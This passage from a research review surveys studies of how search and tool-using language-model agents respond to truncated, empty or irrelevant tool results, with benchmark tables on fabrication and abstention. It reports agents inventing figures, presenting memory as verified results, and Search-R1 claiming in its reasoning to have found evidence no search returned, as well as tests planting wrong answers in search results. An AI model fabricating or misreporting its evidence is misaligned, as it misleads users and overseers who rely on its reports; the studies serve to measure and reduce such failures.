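Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism behind these fabrications "silent ingestion". The agent accepts the damaged data without repeating the call or flagging a problem, then uses that data in its answer. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

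When a fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that agents fabricate under pressure after repeated failures have used up their steps.

The comparison between low-retry and high-retry runs is weaker than it looks. A call that returns truncated data never visibly fails, so the agent has little reason to retry it. Runs with truncated data therefore fall mostly into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

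Kaynar and colleagues get better evidence by counting how often agents repeated the specific call that had returned damaged data. In 554 of 609 runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, so agents rarely check. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in fabrication. The experiment can't show whether checking would help, because only 55 runs repeated the call more than once and a repeat returned damaged data again.

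In index holes, most wrong answers copy text from an irrelevant passage, which fits silent ingestion. Plausible text can also displace an answer the model already knows. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Fourteen models adopted the wrong answer an average of 68.0% of the time. The rate was 56.4% on questions they had answered correctly without search. It fell to 12.6% when the planted answer was unrelated to the question, such as the number 11 for the chancellor's name.

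Agents catch more of these faults when they write out their reasoning before each action (chain-of-thought). When Kaynar and colleagues removed this reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for every model and every type of fault. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures.

A result from Kraishan seems to contradict this. Reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they reply, treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same family. However, Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, whereas Kraishan's judge read what the agent said next. A reasoning model might notice a fault while deliberating and not mention it. That would fit Kraishan's finding that reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Evidence from Yang and colleagues supports Kaynar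 and colleagues' result. In two sizes of Qwen3, the reasoning versions adopted plausible but wrong search results 18 to 19 points less often than the non-reasoning versions.

Telling an agent to be honest helps only when the agent can see that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the agent was refused permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was truncated.

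### Replacing irrelevant passages with a refusal

Neither Sethi and colleagues nor Kaynar and colleagues tested document search, but Chandradevan and colleagues did. They used their index holes to see what agents do when the search tool returns a refusal instead of irrelevant passages. The tool returned the refusal after every search in the runs with holes, and never when the index was intact. A real tool can't detect its misses that reliably, so the results show roughly the largest effect a refusal could have.

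They wrote the refusal in five ways. The last column gives the percentage of index holes on which the agent abstained, averaged over Natural Questions and HotpotQA and over three agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5):

| Wording | What the agent receives | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary tool) | Irrelevant passages | 24.4 |
| Soft warning | The usual passages, below a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2 |
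| Empty list | A list of results with nothing in it | 79.4 |
| Bare token | A short code meaning "no result" | 79.5 |
| Explanation | The code, with a note that the search found nothing reliable and the index may lack the information | 83.7 |
| Directive | The explanation, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

Removing the passages has the largest effect. An empty list with no explanation raised abstention by 55 points, while a warning above the usual passages raised it by 5. Chandradevan and colleagues suggest that the agent fixes on whatever passages it can see. When the empty list came with an explanation, wrong answers from these three agents fell from 64.5% to 10.5%, so nearly all of the extra abstentions replaced errors.

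Abstention rates differ widely between agents, which the average does not show. The next table gives each agent's rate in index holes, averaged over the two collections and rounded. The "prompt" column gives the rates from the earlier test, which added an instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool and prompt | Explanation | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
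| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 5 |

The Qwen models abstain almost every time they see the explanation. Haiku 4.5 abstains more often with the directive than with the explanation. The difference is largest on Natural Questions, where its abstention rate rises from 34.2% to 69.6%.

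Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly reacted to either wording. With the explanation, they abstained on 3.2% of the holes on average, compared with 17.3% when the instruction was in their prompt. They answered 39% of the holes correctly from memory, compared with 37% with the ordinary tool. On Natural Questions, Sonnet 5.5 roughly doubled its searches before answering, while Opus 5.5 did not search more.

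Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 break no instruction when they answer from memory after receiving the explanation, which is only a statement that the search found nothing. An agent can accept that and still give an answer it remembers. The sentence in the prompt, however, is an instruction to answer "unknown" when the search results hold no evidence. Chandradevan and colleagues recommend placing such instructions in the prompt for these two models and in the tool's reply for Haiku and Qwen. The directive's milder advice had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but its wording also differs from the prompt's, so the experiment doesn't show whether placement or wording made the difference.

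Search-R1 also kept answering, but it had little to recall, and only about 5% of its answers were right. After an explanation, it searched more often but still answered. In 72% of its wrong runs, it claimed in its reasoning to have found something that no search had returned. In one run, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four consecutive refusals and no passages. A reader of that reasoning would conclude that a search had succeeded. Chandradevan and colleagues link its failure to abstain to its exact-match reward, which gave no credit for "unknown".

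### Where a visible failure helps

Together, the three experiments suggest that a visible failure helps most when the model could not have known the answer, and least when a strong model can recall one. This is an inference, because none of them varied both the tool's reply and whether the model could know the fact, and the experiments used different models.

An explicit error or refusal from the tool prevents more guessing when the model can't recall the answer. No model can recall a fictional account balance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented one under the deployment prompt when the tool returned an explicit error. Opus 5.5 can recall many facts from Wikipedia, and a refusal hardly changes what it does. The Qwen models fall in between because their questions are about public facts, but they can recall few of the answers. A refusal stops nearly all of their guesses.

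Two results complicate this. Search-R1 recalls little and still ignores refusals, so training can outweigh a lack of knowledge. Opus 5.5 also keeps answering when its memory is wrong. With the explanation, its answers were wrong on 46% to 47% of the holes, though string matching exaggerates that figure. Whether a model answers may therefore depend on whether it can produce an answer it is confident in, rather than whether it knows the right one.

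*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, by Xu and Wu (2026), contains evidence against the idea that the strongest models pay less attention to messages from tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models on tasks that require an action, so the models can't complete them by recalling a fact. In one group of tasks, the agent's login has expired and it has a tool for logging in again.

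When the error message gave only the cause, the agents logged in and completed 82% of these tasks on average. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the message asking the agents to run a terminal command, which they could not do. The completion rate fell to 45% because the agents stopped instead of using the login tool they had. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model tested, fell from 75% to 6%.

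A single line in a tool's reply can therefore have a large effect on a strong model that has no remembered answer. However, these are OpenAI models, and the study did not test Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 on the same tasks.

### How often real tools fail silently

In the experiments above, the researchers chose how the tool would fail, whereas *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined how commercial data services respond to requests that contain a mistake. One people-search service uses the term "vp" for vice presidents. A request with "vp" found 28,417 people. The same request with "vice_president" found none, and both replies carried the normal success code. An agent that receives the second reply can't tell whether nobody matches or the service didn't recognise the term.

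A service can also ignore a search condition it can't parse and return too much. When a query gave the company size as "51-200", with a hyphen instead of a comma, the same service returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size limit. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than an empty reply because nothing about it looks suspicious.

They sent 219 slightly altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Leaving aside those that the service interpreted correctly, the outcome depended on how the vendor had published its rules:

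- Where the rule was in a form that software can check, all 111 requests produced an error. An intermediary's checking software raised 110 of these before the request reached the vendor.
- Where the rule appeared only in a sentence of documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently.

Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public descriptions of such services, which contained 721,320 parameters (the individual fields that a request can fill in). They found that only 15.2% of these parameters had a rule that software can check.

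The researchers sent incorrect requests on purpose, so these numbers don't show how often ordinary calls fail silently. The numbers also come from cheap, read-only services available through one intermediary, Monid. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and they have published their data.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions that caused this problem. In 94 runs the agent got zero results. In 41% of these runs it told the user that no such people or records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. It tried a different value in only 11 runs and never recovered a result that way. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" without telling the user that the figure came from parametric memory.

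An empty result is hard for an agent to interpret and hard to score because it can mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search missed it. An agent can honestly report that "the search found no record of Hanna Kvitt's schooling", but an empty list can't support the claim that "Hanna Kvitt had no formal training". *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) counts even "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the agent presents it as a verified result. This partly explains the paper's 56.6% rate for four older models after silent failures, which isn't comparable with the 8.1% that Sethi and colleagues found for empty results.

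Silent failures also occur in scientific databases, where the missing part may be a single field. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 biology and medicine resources. In one case, a database's interface left out the organism for a model that its website lists in full. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The researchers chose resources they already suspected of having faults, so the count doesn't show how common silent failures are. They also noticed that the agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as a service that was down, but often didn't mention that a result might be cut short.

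## What happens when only one hop of the chain is missing?

A gap at one hop can cause errors in every later hop, because the agent uses each sub-answer to write its next search query. If it guesses a sub-answer, the later searches may return accurate documents about the wrong person or place. Few experiments have measured this directly by removing the evidence for only one hop. In a related test, whose questions contain a step that nobody can answer, the best of ten models stopped for the right reason 42.9% of the time.

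### How a guess misdirects later searches

In the library example, the agent found the architect but not her school. Suppose instead that the index lacks the page of local history that names Hanna Kvitt but still holds her biography. A run could then go like this:

1. The agent searches for the designer of the Ostrey town library. One of the five passages describes a library in a neighbouring town, which Emil Sorde designed.
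2. The agent takes Sorde to be the architect of the Ostrey library, although no passage supports this.
3. It searches for "Emil Sorde architect education" and finds a biography that places him at the Halvik Institute.
4. It answers "the Halvik Institute" and cites the biography.

Sorde's biography is real and accurate, so a reader who checks the citation sees no problem. The mistake is in step 2, which the reply may not mention. Kvitt's biography is still in the index, but a query about Sorde is unlikely to find it, so the agent misses two documents although the index lacks only one. When the missing document is the one for the last hop, no later hop is affected, and the agent can still report that Kvitt designed the library.

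Agents can make this kind of mistake even when the index holds everything they need. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it search drift in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. In their example, an agent is asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the agent settles on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and spends its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

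A search log doesn't show whether the tool couldn't find a passage or the agent never asked for it. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues kept the documents and the search tool fixed and gave the agent a checklist of open sub-questions. If the agent found a passage only with the checklist, the tool must have been able to find it without one. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, wrong answers attributed to a missing passage fell from 382 to 234, but wrong answers overall fell only from 551 to 533. Part of the first drop is relabelling, because they counted a reasoning error whenever the agent ticked off a sub-question before it had the evidence, which couldn't happen without a checklist.

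A guess can also be a sensible search query if the agent uses it to search for the missing hop. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that, after six failed queries on a hop, has the model guess the answer and then searches for the guess. In the library example, it would search for Sorde together with the Ostrey library, and a validation step would check the hop before the agent moved on. The agent in the run above made the mistake of skipping this check and going straight to Sorde's education.

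### How the chance of a right answer falls

Suppose a question has $k$ hops, and the agent recalls $m$ of the sub-answers from memory and reads the other $k-m$ in documents. Let $p$ be the chance that a sub-answer it reads is right, and $q$ the chance that one it recalls is right. If the hops are independent, and the final answer is right only when every hop is, the chance of a right final answer is

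$$P = p^{\,k-m}\,q^{\,m}.$$

As an illustration, take $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.45$. The second figure is close to Opus 5.5's record on the Natural Questions index holes, where about 44% of the answers it gave were right. For a three-hop question:

| Hops recalled | Calculation | Chance of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95³ | 86% |
| 1 | 0.95² × 0.45 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.95 × 0.45² | 19% |
| 3 | 0.45³ | 9% |

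Each recalled hop multiplies the chance by $q/p$, which is a little under a half here.

Independence means that getting one hop right doesn't change the chance of getting the others right. This assumption often fails. For example, a model that learned about Kvitt from a biographical dictionary may know both what she designed and where she studied. In the extreme case, two recalled hops are always right or wrong together, and the chance of getting every hop right is 0.95 × 0.45, or 43%, instead of the 19% under independence.

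A wrong sub-answer can also lead to a right final answer. In the MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, an agent that guesses Derry instead of Belfast still arrives at Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. The shortcuts that Trivedi and colleagues tried to remove also make this possible, because they let the model answer without the earlier hop.

Measured scores don't follow a constant rate per hop either. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter search agent correctly answered 40% of two-hop MuSiQue questions, 22% of three-hop questions and 10% of four-hop questions, scored by exact match. At a constant rate, 40% on two hops would mean about 63% per hop, which would give 25% on three hops and 16% on four. The measured scores are lower, so the hops in longer chains are probably harder.

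Unsupported hops show a different pattern. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, trained a small classifier to flag hops whose retrieved passages lack the needed fact. They then compared the number of flags with the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini on the whole question:

| Flagged hops | Right final answers | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 556 |
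| One | 52.9% | 868 |
| Two | 44.9% | 690 |
| Three | 38.8% | 255 |
| Four | 8.5% | 47 |

The first flagged hop is associated with a drop in accuracy of about a quarter, and the second and third with drops of about 15% each. Nearly half the questions with two flagged hops still get a correct answer. Some of these answers may come from memory or a shortcut. In other cases the flag is probably wrong, since the classifier agreed with its reference labels on only 79.4% of hops.

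### Finding the hop that failed

Because a wrong final answer doesn't show which hop failed, Mo and colleagues had a model read all the passages retrieved up to each hop and judge whether they answered the correct sub-question. On MuSiQue, the passages were judged to answer it for 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. This decline is consistent with early mistakes sending later searches to the wrong entity, but only the longest questions have a fourth hop, so part of the decline may reflect harder questions.

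In *AgenticRAGTracer*, You, Yu and Zhang (2026) built 1,305 questions of two to four hops by extending shorter questions one hop at a time. When a model fails a four-hop question, they can check how it did on the shorter versions. They deleted nothing from the index, so their results describe ordinary failures.

GPT-5's exact-match score fell from 48.4% on two-hop chains to 22.6% on the 84 four-hop chains. On those four-hop chains, the longest version GPT-5 could answer averaged 2.4 hops. The average for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.83, so it often failed at the first hop.

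The number of steps an agent takes is also informative. GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it answered a four-hop chain correctly and 8.3 when it didn't. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers averaged only 2.8 steps, which suggests that it often stopped before finishing the chain. You et al. conclude that failing agents either stop too early or continue aimlessly. The weaker models' averages for right answers are unreliable because they are based on so few cases. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got only four of the 84 chains right.

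Most failures were traced to the agent's first plan. One question was about the home city of the team against which a football player kicked his sixth career game-winner. The agent planned to look up the first professional team the player had faced, which the question never mentions, and then that team's city and the surrounding trading area. Every sub-answer in such a chain could have a supporting document, so catching the error would also require checking that the agent had asked the right sub-questions.

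### Questions with a step that nobody can answer

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested what agents do when a chain can't be completed. They took single-hop questions already known to be unanswerable and joined them to steps built from the links between Wikipedia articles. This gave 889 questions of two to five steps, each with one broken step:

| Cause | Questions | Example of a broken step |
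|---|---|---|
| False premise | 486 | Which team does Bo Jackson play for now? (He retired in the 1990s.) |
| Unknown answer | 317 | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| Missing context | 86 | What criteria did "we" have to meet to adopt the euro? (Nothing identifies "we".) |

The broken step can come at the start, in the middle or at the end of the chain. A question about who will host the 2050 edition of the competition Cuba first entered in 1900 breaks at the end. If it asked instead for the host country's official language, the break would be in the middle. A question about the most valuable team in Bo Jackson's current league breaks at the start.

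These questions have no proper answer, whereas a question whose document is missing from the index does. Hanna Kvitt did study somewhere, so a model might recall the school and a fuller index could supply it, but no model can recall the host of the 2050 Olympics. The agent should explain what is wrong with an unanswerable question, but when a document is missing, it should report that the search found no evidence. In both cases the agent has to stop partway along a chain, but because of these differences, the results below can't be read as rates for missing documents.

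Xie and colleagues ran ten models with a search tool that returned three documents per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and allowed eight searches. They didn't tell the models to decline unanswerable questions, and they turned off extended reasoning. A judging model sorted the replies, and agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 86. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Stopped for the right reason | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches | Right stops: root / middle / end |
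|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 | 29.6 / 31.2 / 55.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 29.5 | 59.8 | 6.5 | 19.0 / 20.8 / 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 / 11.7 / 36.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2 | 72.7 | 0.1 | 16.7 / 7.8 / 38.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.0 | 39.9 | 33.9 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 32.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.7 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 13.9 / 6.9 / 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0 | 35.1 | 47.0 | 8.8 / 5.2 / 27.1 |
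| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 | 18.5 / 7.8 / 19.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6 | 32.5 | 51.2 | 9.7 / 3.9 / 24.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8 | 35.5 | 50.4 | 8.8 / 3.5 / 21.7 |

The few remaining runs ended in a refusal that gave a wrong or vague reason.

A model may invent few answers because it runs out of searches, not because it is cautious. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 26.1% of the questions, but on more than half it used all its searches and never replied. Xie and colleagues didn't prompt for a final answer after the eighth search, so nobody knows how many of these runs would have ended in a guess.

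Every model did best when the break came at the end of the chain, where the user asks directly for what nobody knows. When the break comes earlier, the user asks for something further along the chain, and searching for that can return plausible material. Xie and colleagues conclude that later goals hide the broken step. This is likely, but the groups also differ in other ways. A chain that breaks in the middle has at least three steps, because the break needs a step on each side, while a chain that breaks at the end may have only two. False premises, which every model handled best, make up 59% of both the middle and end groups but only 41% of the root group.

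As questions went from two steps to five, the rate of correct stops fell from 51.5% to 35.4% for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.2% to 19.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.2% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. The extra steps mostly made each model's usual failure more common. Qwen3.6-27B ran out of searches on 39.8% of two-step questions and 73.4% of five-step ones, while GPT-5.4 kept answering. The decline wasn't steady, since GPT-5.4 did slightly better on five-step questions than on four-step ones, though only 79 questions have five steps.

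Models stopped correctly on 17.1% to 59.0% of questions with false premises, 11.0% to 27.4% of questions with unknown answers and 1.2% to 11.6% of questions with missing context. A document can contradict a false premise, but it can't show that a word in the question is unclear. In the euro question, for example, Qwen3.5-397B assumed that "we" meant the United Kingdom and answered.

When models did refuse, they named the right reason in 84.7% to 98.4% of cases. Xie and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal, not understanding what is wrong. These rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that refuses only after spotting the flaw will nearly always name it, and the rates exclude runs where the model didn't refuse. In roughly half of the runs that ended with a reply, neither the retrieved documents nor the model's own text contained enough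 evidence of the flaw.

In other runs, the agent had evidence that the question was unanswerable and answered anyway. One question asked for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough to show that the scientist was Isaac Newton and that the question made no sense. The agent kept searching, switched to Olivia Newton-John and gave a release date for "Magic". This is the reverse of the Sorde error, since the agent replaced a correct earlier sub-answer to make the last hop answerable.

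Xie and colleagues also ran the same questions without search, and nine of the ten models correctly refused to answer more often that way. Adding search turned 20.4% to 67.3% of a model's correct refusals into failures, and corrected only 4.2% to 16.9% of its failures. For example, Kimi-K2.5 pointed out without search that Bo Jackson no longer plays. With search, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for the team, and named the most valuable team in its league.

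The overturned share probably exaggerates the harm. Each question was run once in each mode, so some refusals would have flipped even between two identical runs. A run that used up its searches also counts as overturned, even though the agent gave no false answer. The overall rates are safer to compare. With search, right stops fell from 34.4% to 16.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 28.5% to 25.2% for GPT-5.4, and rose from 41.4% to 42.9% for Qwen3.5-397B.

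### Answerable questions with one piece of evidence missing

The best-known test of this case is MuSiQue-Full, which Trivedi and colleagues released alongside their ordinary questions. The model has no search tool. It receives a question and 20 paragraphs, and must judge whether the paragraphs are sufficient and, if so, answer the question. Each question comes in two versions, one with sufficient paragraphs and one without. To make the insufficient version, Trivedi and colleagues picked one sub-question at random and rebuilt the set of paragraphs so that none contained its answer.

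They scored the two versions as a pair. A model that misjudges whether either version is sufficient scores zero for the pair. Otherwise, it gets its answer score on the sufficient version. A model that always replies "insufficient" therefore scores zero. One of the researchers judged 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

This procedure often removes more than one hop. If the chosen sub-question is about the library's architect, the procedure removes every paragraph that contains the name "Hanna Kvitt", including her biography. The model then can't find the right biography by another route. Only removing the last hop is likely to leave the rest of the chain intact.

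The models that Trivedi and colleagues tested are long out of date, but Yun and Kim (2026), in *IterCOMP*, ran a related test on somewhat newer ones. They gave each model a question and sub-answers instead of paragraphs, and asked whether the sub-answers were enough. Some sets had every sub-answer, and others had only those up to an intermediate hop. GPT-4o recognised 97.8% of the incomplete sets as incomplete, and Llama-3.1-8B recognised 87.1%. When the set was incomplete, GPT-4o usually proposed a follow-up question related to the missing hop.

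GPT-4o was worse at recognising complete sets, accepting 81.8% of them for two-hop questions and 67.8% for four-hop questions, so some of its success on incomplete sets came from a tendency to call evidence insufficient. The task is also much easier than an agent's. The sub-answers were short and correct, the missing part always came at the end, and the prompt asked directly whether the evidence was enough. A search agent has to decide to check this itself while reading pages of irrelevant text.

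Experiments that delete evidence from a searchable index don't isolate a single hop. Chandradevan and colleagues removed the articles for both hops of each HotpotQA question. Zeng and colleagues say only that they removed the "gold supporting passages", and they don't report results by hop. In their test, giving Qwen3.5-Plus a keyword search tool that could require or exclude particular words raised the share of MuSiQue questions it declined to answer from 72.8% to 80.8% and lowered its wrong answers from 17.5% to 11.0%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a precise query that keeps failing is a clearer sign of missing evidence than a list of loosely related passages.

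The single-paper test in *MuninAI* did remove exactly one source per question, but it had no later hop for a wrong guess to misdirect.

Few if any published experiments have deleted the evidence for one hop from a live index, left the other hops intact and compared results by the position of the missing hop. The questions from You et al. would suit such a test because the team kept a question only if a model could no longer answer it when any one of its supporting documents was withheld.

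## Why do agents answer, or search on, when they can tell that the results are useless?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. Agents may not notice that the results are useless, their training may reward guessing, or their instructions may leave them no way to decline. Experiments show that agents do notice when results are plainly off topic, but many failures still occur because they miss subtler problems. The training explanation rests mainly on a theoretical argument, which fits much of the data but not all of it. Experiments also support the instruction explanation, since adding a short instruction removed most fabrications in one test. Even together, the three don't fully explain why an agent keeps searching after calling one result after another useless.

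### Judging a result and acting on it

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) recorded agents' judgements of each search result separately from their next actions. Each question comes from HotpotQA and has its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which hold the supporting facts. The agent has eight actions in total, and can use each one to search the library, look up a keyword in the current article or submit an answer.

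The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's library. In one version of the test, every result fails. In the others, the tool recovers after one, two or three failures, starts failing at the third result, or works throughout. An agent therefore can't do well by always giving up at once or by always persisting.

After each result, the test program copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model whether the last result was useful for answering the question. The model had to reply with one word, "USEFUL" or "USELESS", and the program then discarded the copy. Zhang and colleagues call this a side channel because the original conversation continues without the added question or reply. For most models, they collected the judgments afterwards by replaying recorded runs.

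Every model with recorded judgments labelled the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most could also recognise good results, with four of the six labelling a supporting paragraph useful at least 77% of the time when it first appeared. Search-R1 was the clear exception, since it also labelled 89% of the genuine results useless.

The judgments had little influence on what the agents did. The next table covers the runs in which every search failed:

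| Agent | Questions with five "useless" judgments in a row | Answered after that |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

On the other questions, the agents nearly always searched until their actions ran out. Qwen2.5-7B answered 156 of all 300 questions, typically after a single useless result, but it rarely answered once it had received a fifth. The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 5, did better than most, using up its actions on only 45% of the questions where a parallel run had produced five judgments that the results were useless.

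These agents had no action for abstaining, so they could stop only by submitting an answer. When the tool failed, that meant answering from memory. An agent that searched to the end therefore didn't break the evidence-only rule. But a program can end the search by asking for a final answer, and the agent then has to abstain or guess. The program in the index-hole test did this after eight searches.

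Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents knew that the results were useless but expected the next search to work. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success if it continued and if it answered now. The estimates were wrong in different directions for different models, and the agents didn't follow them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

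The three smallest models also did worse when they continued. They were right at most 7% of the time, compared with 15% to 17% when the program made them answer after they had judged results useless for the fifth time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of its 284 questions (40%) when the program made it answer.

Asking the side-channel question might prompt a judgment that the agent would not have made otherwise. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared the side-channel answers with the judgments that the four open general-purpose models wrote in their own reasoning, and the two agreed 87% to 96% of the time. After writing five judgments of "useless" in a row, the three smallest models answered on at most 0.4% of questions and Qwen3-32B on 6%.

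The results above concern paragraphs from unrelated questions, which are easy to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues also tested two harder kinds of failure. When the paragraphs were on the question's topic but lacked the supporting facts, the models called them useless 84% to 97% of the time. They did so 76% to 97% of the time when given the right articles with the supporting sentences removed. So agents miss some failures when the text looks relevant. This fits the index-hole results, where most wrong answers copied a span from an irrelevant passage.

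### What agents stop on

If agents don't stop because results are useless, they may stop for some other reason, such as the number of steps they have taken. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step. Suppose that two agents have each seen five results and judged the last one useless. One agent judged all five useless, while the other judged its second result useful. If useless results make an agent stop, it should answer more often in the first case. The measure is

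$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}),$$

averaged over decisions after three to six results. It is positive for an agent that stops on accumulated useless results and zero for one that stops at a fixed step. A simpler comparison, between long and short runs of failures, can't separate the two. An agent that always answers at its sixth action also answers more often after long runs, just because long runs take time.

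The researchers then changed the agent's prompt or the program around it. The first row is the basic prompt, and each of the others adds something to it:

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to use memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
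| Enforced rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A negative value isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that found something useful earlier may have good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of each additional judgment that results were useless, while holding earlier useful results constant. With the basic prompt, one more such judgment lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by only one or two percentage points.

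One sentence added to the agent's instructions allowed it to answer from its own knowledge if the search results didn't help. This hardly changed how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved. Qwen3-8B answered earlier, but regardless of the evidence. When the search tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

**A stated budget.** This prompt gave the same permission but also set a limit of eight actions, showed a countdown, and said that not answering would count as wrong. With every search failing, Llama-3.1-8B answered 215 of 300 questions instead of 4, and Qwen3-8B answered 235 instead of 8. Both usually answered on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls to the failing tool and got no more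 questions right.

In one test, the prompt told the agent to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule, and only partly. In another test, the program wrote each judgment and the running count into the conversation. The three smallest models still didn't stop when the count reached the limit, so losing count doesn't explain their failure to stop.

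The program enforced a stopping rule by removing the search and lookup actions after the agent judged five results in a row useless. The agent could then only submit an answer. The values in the last row are positive because of this design. The increase in right answers is better evidence. When every search failed, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none right to 38%, and Qwen3-32B went from 2.7% to 26.7%.

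Part of this gain comes from making the agent answer at all. When the program received "useless" signals at the same overall rate but at random steps, Qwen2.5-7B kept about three quarters of its gain across the six versions of the test, and Llama-3.1-8B kept about half. Forcing an answer also produces many wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 170 of the 284 questions where it had to answer. A designer who wants an agent to follow the evidence-only rule could keep the trigger but make the agent abstain.

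Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where every search failed, compared with 11% with it off. But in that mode it also answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions when the first two searches failed and the third would have worked.

### Noticing that information is missing

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found a related gap in models with no search tool. They used questions that leave out a necessary fact, many of them mathematical or medical. A judging model read each model's reasoning to see whether it recognised that something was missing, and checked whether the final reply abstained. All figures are percentages:

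| Model | Prompt | Noticed | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Ordinary | 45.3 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Check first | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Ordinary | 52.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Check first | 72.8 | 65.8 |

With the ordinary prompt, both models answered about 60% of the questions on which they had detected the problem. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap. These cases made up about a third of the questions that the DeepSeek model answered when it should have declined, and 40% of Qwen's. Failure to detect the problem was therefore more common here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' test. That is plausible, because a missing fact is harder to spot than a paragraph about something else.

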